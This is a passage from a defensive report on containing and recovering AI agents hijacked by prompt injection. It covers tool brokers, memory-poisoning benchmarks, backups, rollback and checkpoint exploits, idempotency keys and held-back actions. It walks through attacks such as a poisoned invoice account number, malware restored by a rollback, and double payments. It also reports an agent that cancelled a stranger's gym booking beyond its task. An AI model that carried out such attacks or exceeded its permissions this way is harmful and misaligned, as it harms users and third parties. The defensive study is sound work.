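For an ordinary bill, the two automatic checks are enough. If the account is wrong, the register signer refuses, and the payment needs the clerk's signature. Attackers who take over one signer can't authorize a payment unless they satisfy or deceive another. The agents should hold no part of the key, because a prompt injection could make a model use it or give it away.

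Requiring two signers out of three also lets payments continue when one machine fails. If each signer is independently offline 1% of the time, a scheme that needs both of two signers stops about 2% of the time, while one that needs any two of three stops about 0.03% of the time. The weak point is the clerk, who together with the purchase order check can override the register, so the company may want to require all three signatures when an account number changes. The bank must also verify the signatures. If it can't, the company needs a gateway that does, which becomes another trusted component.

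### Objections to brokers

A broker can't stop harmful actions that break none of its rules. A registered supplier could send an inflated bill just below the limit. A hijacked agent could pay real suppliers months early and leave the company short of cash. Parallax checks the command that runs a script but not the script itself, so an agent could write a harmful program in one permitted step and run it in another. A broker also can't catch an injection that produces no tool call, such as one that makes the agent falsely tell a clerk that the print shop has already confirmed its new account by phone.

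The broker can still cap the damage from actions it cannot judge. If the accounts agent can send at most £10,000 a day and someone checks the bank statement every seven days, a hijacked agent can misdirect at most £70,000 before the check. Checking daily cuts this to £10,000 without restricting the agent further. This calculation doesn't work for harm that a single permitted action may cause in full, such as leaking a customer list.

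Another objection is that tight limits make agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. The loss is therefore shrinking as models improve, though it is still considerable. Owners also have to write and update the policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, finds this hard and doubts that ordinary users will manage it.

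Some of the tasks that a fixed plan rules out are dangerous anyway. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside text. Without a defence, attacks on one small model succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a web page listed, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for more precise requests. A fixed plan rules out the first kind of task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, openly accepts this loss of usefulness and recommends designs that stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction suits a general assistant poorly, but an accounts agent gives up much less because it does the same few things every day.

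The broker also becomes the obvious target, because an attacker who controls it no longer needs to fool the model. It is new software written for one company, the kind that failed at Anthropic. An attacker who cannot break in could still halt the company's payments by flooding the broker with doubtful requests, so each agent needs its own quota.

Concentrating the risk is still an improvement if the broker is small. A few hundred lines of code that compare account numbers and add up totals are much easier to test than a language model, and the company can replicate them. Replication doesn't protect against someone who is allowed to change the rules. Permission to edit the broker's limits and the supplier register is as useful to a thief as the bank token, so no agent should have it.

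## How is a compromised agent returned to a clean state?

A tool broker can refuse the £4,800 transfer, but the false account number stays in the agent's supplier notes. The agent will probably request the same transfer when the print shop's next bill is due, and the notes may eventually cause harm that the broker has no rule against. Someone has to clean the agent, and a restart cleans only some of its parts.

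### What a restart leaves behind

| Part | In the accounts agent | How to clean it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text the model is working from, including the invoice | End the session |
| Sandbox | Files and programs the agent made while working | Delete it and start a new one |
| Self-state | Supplier notes, standing instructions, settings | Work out which entries are false, then restore or repair |
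| Credentials | Mailbox password, bank token | Revoke them and issue new ones |
| Scheduled jobs and sub-agents | A weekly payment run, a helper that chases receipts | Stop them all and restart only those that someone can account for |

The context window and the sandbox are easy to discard because the harness can build new ones for every session, as Anthropic does in claude.ai. The owner loses only unfinished work. If the accounts agent handles one invoice per session, text hidden in one invoice cannot affect how it handles the next unless the agent saved something.

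Self-state persists between sessions by design, because without it an agent would start every day knowing nothing about the company's suppliers. Anthropic warns that an injection in an agent's memory, instruction files, shared folders or scheduled-job files loads again each time the agent starts.

Credentials are a separate problem because a thief can use a copied bank token from another computer, whatever the company does to the agent. Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen copy works, but they help much less when the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent will receive the next token too. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has its own token with fewer rights than the user's login, and revoking it leaves the user's login working, which makes it easier to revoke the token on suspicion alone.

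If the company restores the notes before stopping the scheduled jobs, one of those jobs may write the false account number back that night. It is safer to stop the jobs and sub-agents first, then revoke the credentials, restore the self-state, and only then start a new session.

### Attacks on files the agent is allowed to change

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis et al., 2026) tests how well an operating system can protect an agent's self-state. It assumes that the attacker has hijacked the agent through something it read and can make it do anything its user account permits, but has no other access to the machine. It also assumes that the operating system, monitoring tools and protected backups are out of the agent's reach and remain trustworthy.

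However, the agent is supposed to edit some of these files. The operating system receives the same kind of request from the agent's account to write to the notes whether the agent is saving the print shop's new phone number or a fraudster's account number. A rule based only on the account, the file and the type of operation has to allow both or block both.

The researchers classified attacks by target (memory, instructions or configuration), method and size. An attacker can modify, add or delete text, or make a file unreadable. The last method works because some agents treat an unreadable file as missing and continue without it. The smallest attacks change at most four bytes, enough to alter a digit in an account number. The possible combinations of target, method and size give 23 kinds of attack.

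The tests used 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, planted text led a model to write the malicious content itself, and in the other 20 the researchers carried out the harmful file operation directly from the agent's account. They compared these with normal runs of coding, answering research questions, computer operations and general assistance. They trained the detectors on 176 normal runs and kept another 60 to count false alarms.

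The prevention tests covered six ways of altering a memory file: overwriting it, adding to it, emptying it, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and resetting its permissions before overwriting it. Marking the file read-only stopped three of these. Three stronger Linux controls (the immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock) stopped all six, but they also stopped an update the operator had approved.

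The detectors had a similar problem.

| Detector | What raises an alarm | Attacks caught | Normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE | Any change to a self-state file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | A change that matches a written rule | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual pattern of links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
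| Statistics for each workload | A write of unusual size or timing | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | A learned combination of size, timing and similar features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a set of small trees | The same features | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE detects any change to the agent's files, and most changes are legitimate. Its 32 false alarms came from exactly the 32 normal runs in which the agent had legitimately changed its own files. The last three detectors raised fewer false alarms, but they could check only the 23 attacks that involved a write of measurable size. CART therefore caught 15 of all 55 attacks. If one run in 1,000 were hijacked, CART would raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 runs and probably miss the real attack.

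The system logs were more useful for cleanup than for detection. In all 21 attacks whose logs the researchers examined, the logs showed which file had changed and that the agent had changed it. They showed the same for 21 matching clean runs, so the logs could not be used to distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones.

Backups worked if the agent could not reach them. A backup under the agent's own account restored the files after ordinary tampering, but an attack that also deleted backups left nothing to restore from. A backup under a separate account survived that attack, and in another test it restored the exact original contents after each of eight attacks.

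These results come from one simplified agent modelled on OpenClaw, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Chen and colleagues expect the same underlying problem on Windows and macOS, because an agent there also uses the same permission for good and bad updates.

### Which backup should the company restore?

The researchers in those experiments knew which backup was clean, but a company usually doesn't. A backup old enough to predate the attack lacks everything the agent has legitimately learned since, while a recent one may contain poisoned data.

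Suppose the company copies the agent's notes every Sunday night and last checked them thoroughly eight weeks ago. Just before this Sunday's copy, a clerk discovers that the notes are poisoned. The injection is equally likely to have arrived on any day since the check. The agent makes ten legitimate changes a week.

| Copy restored | Chance that it is clean | Legitimate changes lost |
|---|---|---|
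| 1 week old | 12.5% | 10 |
| 2 weeks old | 25% | 20 |
| 4 weeks old | 50% | 40 |
| 7 weeks old | 87.5% | 70 |
| 8 weeks old | 100% | 80 |

Without more information, the company has to throw away seven or eight weeks of notes to be reasonably safe. Daily copies would barely help, because the company doesn't know when the attack happened.

The clerk can search every copy for the false account number from the refused transfer. If the number first appears in the three-week-old copy, it arrived during the week before that copy was made, so the company can restore the four-week-old copy. The clerk can then review the 40 or so changes made since and put the genuine ones back. Daily copies do help at this stage, because they narrow the arrival to a single day.

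A search like this works well for an account number, which the agent is unlikely to reword, and less well for an instruction such as "this supplier prefers early payment". It also dates only the entry the clerk knows about, and an attacker may have planted others earlier.

The company also has to keep copies long enough to still have one from before the poisoning. If it deletes them after four weeks and the poison does nothing for five weeks, every remaining copy is poisoned by the time it acts. Old copies of a few text files take up very little space, so there is no good reason to delete them that soon.

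How much a rollback discards depends on the agent's work. In Chen and colleagues' normal runs, coding sessions changed an average of 0.15 self-state files, while operations sessions changed 2.09. More than a third of all sessions changed none. An owner can therefore roll back a coding agent much more freely than one that keeps adjusting its own settings.

Splitting the self-state makes it easier to choose a recovery point. The accounts agent doesn't need to edit its own instructions or configuration, so the harness can load both from an approved copy at every start. Then only the supplier notes need a recovery point.

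### How well does removing poison work?

Several 2026 benchmarks measure poisoned memories and attempts to remove them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested 1,227 cases on ten models. Without a defence, the poison produced the attacker's intended answer 62.6% of the time. Checking each new memory for consistency before saving it cut this to 20.1%, and a combination of defences to 10.7%.

The consistency check worked best against a single false statement, where it reduced successful attacks from 45.4% to 4.8%. It missed more attacks when the poison was spread over several entries. For example, an attacker might mention in separate conversations that the company has two servers, that the new one is faster, and that the new one is at a certain address. Each statement looks harmless, but together they send the agent to the attacker's server. The check did worst against dormant instructions,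 such as one to send a blind copy of the month-end report to an outside address. These still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

Finding poisoned entries is harder than removing them. Once the researchers knew which entries to remove, removing them corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the type of attack.

An agent asked to clean its own memory often removes too much. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), a different research group, ran 310 cases in *MemSecBench* on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. One case resembles the print shop's invoice. A PDF describes a temporary payment procedure that ends on 30 June, the agent saves the procedure without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. Across all cases and combinations, the poison got into memory 84.2% of the time and went on to cause the intended harm 50.3% of the time.

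The researchers then gave each poisoned agent a general clean-up request that did not name the false entry. The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, but did so while keeping all the required legitimate memories in only 56.1%. An operator who checked only whether the poison was gone would have counted many clean-ups that lost legitimate memories as successful.

Results also varied widely between combinations of model, memory system and harness. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, complete repair succeeded 93% of the time in the OpenClaw harness and 24% in the Hermes harness. A company therefore can't use tests of a model or memory system alone to predict how well its own agent will recover.

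Other methods find poisoned memories without relying on the agent. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks stored memories after a failure, partly by estimating how much each one contributed to it, and removes the most suspicious. This greatly reduced further attacks in its own tests, but an adapted version removed only 31% of the faulty memories in a later comparison by other researchers. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing legitimate ones, so that one wrong guess does less damage. This seems too slow for payments, since the agent could still send money to a fraudulent account while the memory of it is being weakened.

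In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies that had tested attacks on agents and published their materials. They found less coverage of persistent and long-running threats than of attacks through prompts and tools.

### Keeping a record of where each memory came from

An append-only memory never overwrites an entry. It stores each one with its source and date, and a correction becomes a new entry that marks the old one as revoked. If the print shop's email turns out to be hostile, the company can revoke every entry that came from it without guessing a recovery point.

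The best direct evidence on restoring a compromised agent comes from *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agent memory. It compares seven ways of cleaning a memory store planted with 30 poisoned entries, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how well it removes the poison, keeps useful entries and prevents the poison from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. A scanner that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because a false entry looks much like a true one. The test was small and used the paper's own benchmark, but the gap is large.

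Deleting memory entries by source failed when the poison was part of a legitimate entry from a trusted source. For example, the accounts agent might summarise a month of supplier news and include one sentence from the hostile email. The summary would then appear to be the agent's own work unless the harness also recorded what the agent read while writing it. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

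Marking a memory entry as revoked doesn't necessarily stop an agent from using it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, 2026) gave five memory systems a revoked company rule and its replacement. The revoked rule allowed an unsafe action, such as releasing software after a single review. Two of the systems returned both rules and ranked the revoked one higher, though one did so only after the researchers switched off its filter. With these two systems, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

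Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text it received showed which rule was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the model read them reduced it to zero. Checking the source would not have helped, since both rules came from the company itself.

Three of the five systems recorded no revocation when the correction arrived as ordinary text. A clerk who tells the agent that an account number is wrong may therefore leave both numbers in its memory. After any repair, the company should also check summaries and linked entries directly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that information may survive there even when an ordinary search no longer finds it.

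### Update brokers, resets and replay

An update broker applies the idea of a tool broker to the agent's own memory. The agent can only propose a change, and software outside the model decides whether to save it. Chen and colleagues suggest this to separate legitimate updates from hostile ones, but they did not test it. *memorywire* includes a simple version, off by default, that hides a proposed memory from the agent until a person approves it. If people had to approve every note, they would soon do so carelessly, as they did with Claude Code's permission requests. A broker for the accounts agent could instead save delivery times automatically, refuse bank details and ask a clerk about new standing instructions.

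A scheduled reset needs no such judgement. Every night the harness restores the notes to an approved version, much as proactive recovery does for servers, so unnoticed poison lasts a day at most. The agent also loses whatever it learned that day unless someone adds it to the approved version, and that person can approve poison by mistake. Resets suit agents that can look up what they need elsewhere, such as the accounts agent, which can read the supplier register each time.

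The company can also rebuild the agent's notes by replay. It starts from an old clean copy and reruns the agent on the trusted inputs received since then, such as clerks' instructions and purchase orders, leaving out emails from strangers. This recovers much of what a plain rollback loses, though the model may write somewhat different notes the second time. The harness has to disconnect the payment tool during the replay so that the agent doesn't pay old bills again.

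*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower kind of replay. The software starts with a failed task and a list of memories already known to be false. It deletes those memories, follows logged links to find the steps that depended on them, keeps any step that also had independent support, and reruns only what the corrected answer needs.

| Repair | Tasks corrected | Corrected tasks that failed again | Legitimate memories kept | Model calls per task |
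|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | None | 4.0 |
| Rerun only the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | All | 5.7 |
| Rerun every step that can be rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | All | 24.0 |

Erasing everything did poorly because many tasks needed information from the erased memories. The second column of percentages comes from asking the last question again with the repaired memory. More than a quarter of the narrow repairs failed this test, mostly where an outdated memory had survived an earlier attempt to delete or update it. Rerunning everything takes about four times as many model calls, but this is worthwhile for an agent that needs repair once or twice a year, because it leads to far fewer relapses.

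These results depend on a correct list of the false memories and a harness that logged what every step read and wrote, and many companies have neither. Logging has to start before the attack, and the log needs the same protection from the agent as the backups.

For the accounts agent, the most useful measure is to keep bank details in the supplier register and out of its notes. A record of sources and a nightly reset would then probably be enough for the rest of the notes. Nightly resets would erase what makes some agents valuable, such as a research assistant that has learned over months, so these agents have a greater need for an update broker and replay.

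### When the clean agent reads the same document

A restored agent runs the same model, and the print shop's email is still in the mailbox, so the agent can be compromised again. Suppose the hidden sentence works on 40% of readings and the agent goes through its inbox every morning. Without resets, the agent has a 92% chance of being compromised within five working days, and once compromised it stays that way. With nightly resets, it is still compromised on 40% of days. To lower that rate, the company has to remove the email or reduce the chance that the hidden sentence works.

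The company also has to find copies of the text. The agent may have attached the invoice to a payment record, quoted it in a shared file or forwarded it to the purchasing agent. Investigators should keep their samples of the attack where no agent can read them, unlike the phishing prompt that Anthropic's staff shared in an internal chat.

After one malicious document is removed, the attacker can still send another with different wording. If the company knows how the attack worked, it can change the rule that failed, for instance by having the update broker reject any account number that arrives by email.

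If nobody can tell which document carried the injection, the restored agent can work through the old inbox with its self-state read-only, no permission to create jobs, and a clerk approving every payment. The injection may mislead the agent again, but its effect on the agent itself will end with the session.

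## What happens to actions that have already taken effect?

Cleaning the accounts agent's notes does not bring back money it has already sent. A smaller case from Australia shows the same difficulty. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a man had asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent had already cancelled the first person's place on the list while testing what it could do, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The gym's booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

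When Andrew asked the agent to undo the change, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Cyber Daily. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have helped, and might have erased its record of whom it had removed. The gym could perhaps have repaired the list from its own records. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian authorities responded by advising people to review and approve their agents' actions, particularly where other users may be involved.

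Fault-tolerance researchers have studied this difficulty since the 1980s as the output commit problem. A computer that returns to a saved state cannot take back messages it has already sent. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) gives the usual rule that a system should release output only when the state that produced it is certain to be recoverable. Otherwise, a crash could leave the system with no record of a payment, and it might pay again after restarting.

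An ordinary program can follow this rule by logging its inputs before it sends anything. After a crash, it reruns the logged inputs, reaches the same state and sends the same message with the same reference number, so the receiver can recognise the repeat. Agents rarely reproduce a message so exactly. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a restored model may write a slightly different request even with its randomness setting at zero, because of rounding in the chips that run it.

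### What a checkpoint saves

Many agent programs save recovery points, or checkpoints, as they work. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such systems and sorted them by recovery boundary, the part of the system that a rollback restores. They tested five in detail.

| Recovery boundary | What a rollback restores | What it leaves out | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Conversation, progress through the task, intermediate results | Project files and running programs | LangGraph, CrewAI |
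| Workspace | Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Running programs and files elsewhere | Hermes, Cline |
| Operating system or virtual machine | The sandbox's files, memory and running programs | Anything the harness stores outside the sandbox | E2B |

Recovery from a crash is more reliable when more of the system's state is restored. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents once during each command-line task they tested. Restoring only the conversation led to a correct recovery 8% to 13% of the time, and restoring the files as well raised this to 28% to 42%. Their system, Crab, recovered correctly every time. It tracks what each step changes in the operating system and saves only what later steps may need. More than 75% of steps needed no checkpoint, so even with a crash in every task, agents took at most 1.9% longer than without a crash.

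*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) focuses on speed, with a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It rolls back files and running programs in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. At that speed, an agent could save a checkpoint before nearly every action. But Crab and DeltaBox restore only the sandbox, so they can't undo anything that has already happened at the bank.

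### When the restored parts don't fit together

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues argue that a rollback can restore every saved part correctly and still leave the agent in a dangerous position. Any approval, test result or assumption that the agent carries across a rollback must fit a history that could really have happened. They call this requirement execution continuity and describe five ways to break it:

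1. **Missing state.** The checkpoint omits something inside the system that the agent will rely on.
2. **Inconsistent state.** The checkpoint combines parts from different moments, such as a note that the tests passed and a file from before the repair.
3. **Changed surroundings.** The outside world has moved on. A restored mailing list may include someone who has since left the company.
4. **Different replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets another result. A random selection of tests might miss a bug that the first selection found.
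5. **Forgotten effects.** An action has changed something outside, but the rollback erased the agent's record of it.

The researchers turned three of these into complete attacks. The first used missing state in Hermes. A malicious skill (a file of instructions for the agent) told the agent to remove malware from some code. Hermes saved a checkpoint just before the edit, so the checkpoint contained the malware. The agent cleaned the code, which then passed a genuine security check. Next, the skill sent the agent to a file that didn't exist and recommended a rollback when the release failed. The rollback restored the malware but kept the passing result, and the agent released the infected code as verified.

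The second attack, in Cline, relied on a change in the agent's surroundings that rollback did not undo. An agent was moving a mailbox to a new system and practising on a test mailbox. The mail service applied each command to whichever mailbox was selected. The agent set up a forwarding rule on the test mailbox, then selected the real one for a harmless check. An attacker's tool caused an error, and the user rolled back the agent's task history. The real mailbox was still selected, so when the agent repeated the forwarding command, the mail service applied it there.

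A command that named the mailbox would have prevented this. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 references in saved agent states whose meaning depended on the moment, such as "now" and "current state". They recommend saving concrete names, times and versions instead.

To see how often the five failures occur, the researchers ran 347 tasks on each of the five systems (1,735 runs in all) and restored each run from a randomly chosen checkpoint. The table gives the share of runs with each failure.

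| System | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed surroundings | Different replay | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

E2B avoided the first two failures because it saves the sandbox's files and memory together. Hermes and Cline can restore files to one point in time and the conversation to another, which explains their high rates of inconsistent state. The systems save checkpoints at different times, so the table does not rank their security.

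The high percentages also include any difference that could change a task's outcome, whether or not it would help an attacker, so they don't mean that an attacker could exploit most rollbacks. However, the researchers built an attack for each of 30 sampled confirmed failures, and all 30 worked. Most of the test tasks involved local files, databases or simulated surroundings, so few had lasting effects elsewhere. The low figures for forgotten effects therefore shouldn't reassure a company whose agent pays bills.

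### One approval, two payments

The third attack produced a double payment in LangGraph. In the accounts agent's case, it could happen if a dishonest supplier ran the service that issues receipts:

1. A clerk approves a £4,800 bill, and the harness saves a checkpoint that says "approved, not yet paid".
2. The agent requests the payment, and the bank transfers the money.
3. As part of the same step, the agent asks the supplier's service for a receipt. The service returns an error, so the step never finishes and the harness saves no new checkpoint.
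4. The harness restores the last checkpoint, which still says "approved, not yet paid".
5. The agent requests the payment again. The supplier now has £9,600 from one approval.

The attacker never touched the bank, the checkpoint or the clerk's approval. Recording the payment before making it doesn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps would leave an unpaid bill marked as paid. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Actions were repeated or skipped in 90 tasks when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first.

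The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that identifies repeated requests as the same one. A bank that supports such keys pays once for each key and answers any repeat with the original result. But the key must survive the rollback. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an agent running on Qwen3-32B made up its own reference for each transfer. It made up a new one after each of ten restores, and the simulated bank paid twice every time. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicate payments.

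The tool broker should therefore create the key and keep it in a log that no agent rollback can change:

1. When the clerk approves the bill, the broker creates a key for that approval and logs it with the invoice, account and amount.
2. The broker logs that it is about to pay, then sends the request with the key.
3. The bank pays, and the broker logs the result.
4. The receipt fails, and the harness restores the agent. The log stays as it was.
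5. The agent requests the payment again. The broker sees that it has already used this approval and returns the logged result without contacting the bank.

If the broker itself crashes after sending the request, its log won't show whether the bank paid. The broker can safely resend the request with the same key, because the bank will either pay for the first time or return the earlier result. If the bank doesn't support keys, the broker should look for the transfer on the bank statement. If the statement is inconclusive, it should ask a clerk.

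Returning a logged result also suits other tools. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) notes that Crab gives a restored agent saved responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions. A restored agent may also ask for something new. Zheng and colleagues propose a defence for this called ACRFence, which they have not tested. It uses a language model to compare the new request with the old one. It returns the old result if the two mean the same thing, and blocks a request with a different recipient until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. For payments, the broker can compare the account and amount exactly, which leaves less room for error.

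A rollback can also let an agent reuse an approval. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, has the agent do it, rewinds the agent and uses the same permission to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

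Few companies can rely on their agent software to handle all this. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 popular frameworks and coding agents and found that none guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Users of these products had reported duplicate emails and repeated charges.

### Holding actions back

A company can avoid having to reverse many actions by checking them before they take effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. File changes go into a temporary copy that only the agent sees, and messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the task ends, the software checks everything together and either releases it or discards it.

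Cordon's check can catch harm spread over several steps, as Parallax's data labels can. Cordon records which results each message came from, so its check can follow a secret key from a log, through the agent's summary, to a message waiting in the outbox.

The researchers wrote 45 risky tasks to test Cordon. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, noticed 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. These tasks contained the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules describe, so it may do worse on other tasks. Once an action leaves the outbox, Cordon can only record it and help people deal with the consequences.

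*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays only the actions it cannot undo. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, and holds the email until they have all succeeded. Meanwhile, it notifies the agent that the email is waiting.

Researchers compared Atomix, which holds emails before they go out, with other methods on 500 emails that should never have been sent. Atomix stopped all 500. Relying on later correction let 400 out, and restoring checkpoints and retrying let out 200. All the methods delivered another 500 emails that were supposed to go out. But when the researchers labelled the unwanted emails wrongly, so that Atomix didn't hold them, 300 got out. An operator should therefore treat an unfamiliar action as irreversible until someone has shown that it can be reversed.

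Holding actions has limits. An agent can't negotiate with a supplier if its emails wait until the negotiation is over. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software outside the two services cannot guarantee that both actions happen or neither does unless the services cooperate.

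A delay window is simpler. The broker accepts a payment but sends it only after a fixed time, during which anyone can cancel it. The delay must be long enough for someone to review the payment. If a clerk reviews waiting payments once a day and each waits 12 hours, about half will go out before the clerk sees them. A 24-hour delay gives the clerk a chance to see every one. A delay that long is acceptable for most bills, but not for urgent actions such as restarting a cooling pump.

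### Making up for an action

After an action has taken effect, a compensating action may repair some of the damage. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in 1987 and called it a saga. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that counteracts it. In the earlier example, if the flight booking fails, the software cancels the car and the hotel, starting with the most recent booking.

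Compensation seldom fully restores the earlier situation. The hotel may charge a fee, and a guest who wanted the room may have gone elsewhere. Putting the stranger back on the gym's waiting list would not have been enough if they had been placed at the bottom or the class had already ended.

Data is easier to repair if the company keeps old versions. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with sandbox checkpoints. Before an agent changes a remote database, the software saves the affected records. To roll back, it reverses the changes, newest first, and then restores the matching sandbox checkpoint. The agent also receives a description of what it tried before, so that it doesn't repeat its mistakes. In the researchers' tests, this added no more than 3% to the time that system and database tasks took.

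Planarian refuses any remote request that it cannot reverse. That rule is safe, but it would stop the accounts agent from paying anyone. The prototype handles only databases, and Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the same data. Suppose the agent saves a wrong phone number for the print shop and a clerk corrects it the next day. A later rollback could replace the clerk's correction with the number from before the agent's change. The software should check that a record still holds the agent's value before restoring the old one.

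A compromised agent should not carry out its own compensation, since it could use the opportunity to do more harm. The broker can compensate for the agent's actions from its log instead, using a new idempotency key for each refund or cancellation so that a retry doesn't repeat it. Old versions of the data, such as backups of the agent's notes, must be stored where the agent can't access them.

### Which actions can anyone reverse?

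Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this approach in *GoEX*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check its code beforehand. Their software let users undo actions where possible and otherwise relied on "damage confinement", such as letting the agent read email but not send it. They suggested that a user might accept the risk of the agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but still deny it access to their bank account.

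Judging results afterwards is reasonable only for actions in the first group below, and for some in the second.

| Group | Action | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Edit a file or database record | Restore the saved version |
| Undo | Delete an email | Put back a copy made before the deletion |
| Compensate | Book a hotel | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Compensate | Pay an honest supplier twice | Ask for a refund or a credit |
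| Compensate | Create a login key | Revoke it, though someone may already have used it |
| Neither | Send an email | Send a correction |
| Neither | Pay a fraudster | Ask the bank for help, with no assurance of getting the money back |
| Neither | Leak a customer list | Warn the customers |

The same action can fall into different groups. An email is easy to cancel while it is still in the outbox, and a deletion is permanent if nobody kept a copy. A bank's software processes payments to a supplier and a fraudster in the same way, but only the supplier is likely to return the money. Operators therefore have to classify an action by its recipient and circumstances as well as by the tool that performs it.

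Leaked data is the clearest case of an effect that nobody can reverse. If an agent reveals a password, the company can change it, which stops further use but doesn't recover anything a thief has already copied. The company can't replace customers' addresses and medical histories. Deleting the agent's copy of the data or restoring the whole sandbox doesn't remove the copies that others hold.

A data leak can't be undone, so limits have to be in place before the agent reads the data. Suppose a company has 40,000 customer records and its support agent normally needs about 50 a day. If the agent can read the whole database, one successful attack could expose all 40,000. If the broker allows 60 records a day and someone notices the attack after a week, the attacker gets at most 420. The agent should also see only the fields it needs, so that each stolen record reveals less. It can answer a question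 about a delivery without the customer's date of birth.

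## How can an operator test whether a deployment tolerates compromise?

A daily limit on customer records contains a leak only if the broker enforces the limit and someone notices the attack in time. To know whether both will happen, a company has to give a tester control of part of the system and measure the damage.

### Two separate questions

Most security tests of agents measure how often attacks succeed. An operator also needs to know how much harm a successful attack causes, because the expected loss from an attack is its probability of success multiplied by that harm.

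Suppose attacks on one company's agent succeed 1% of the time, and a hijacked agent could misdirect £70,000 before anyone stopped it. A second company uses a weaker model that falls for 5% of attacks, but limits on its agent keep the loss to £5,000. Each attempted attack costs the first company £700 on average and the second £250, even though the first would look five times better on a benchmark that reports only attack success.

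A success rate counts every successful attack equally, whether the agent revealed a phone number or emptied an account. The test also usually ends when the agent takes the harmful action, so it doesn't measure how long staff would take to notice or whether the backups work. Baek and colleagues, who examined 11 security benchmarks alongside their 22 studies of attacks, found that results are hard to compare because the tests use such different measures, and that few tests try a defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

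Better models make the second question harder to study. If an attack works 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 1,000 attempts to see one compromised agent. Fokou had this problem with Parallax, the design that separates the model from the engine executing its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack whether Parallax's checks were on or off, so the protected and unprotected agents got the same perfect score. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files in a brief trial, so an operator can't count on every model to refuse.

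### Skipping the model

Fokou's method, assume-compromise evaluation, replaces the model with a test program that sends harmful tool calls directly to the component that validates them and counts how many pass. Safety instructions in the prompt don't affect the result, because there is no model to read them.

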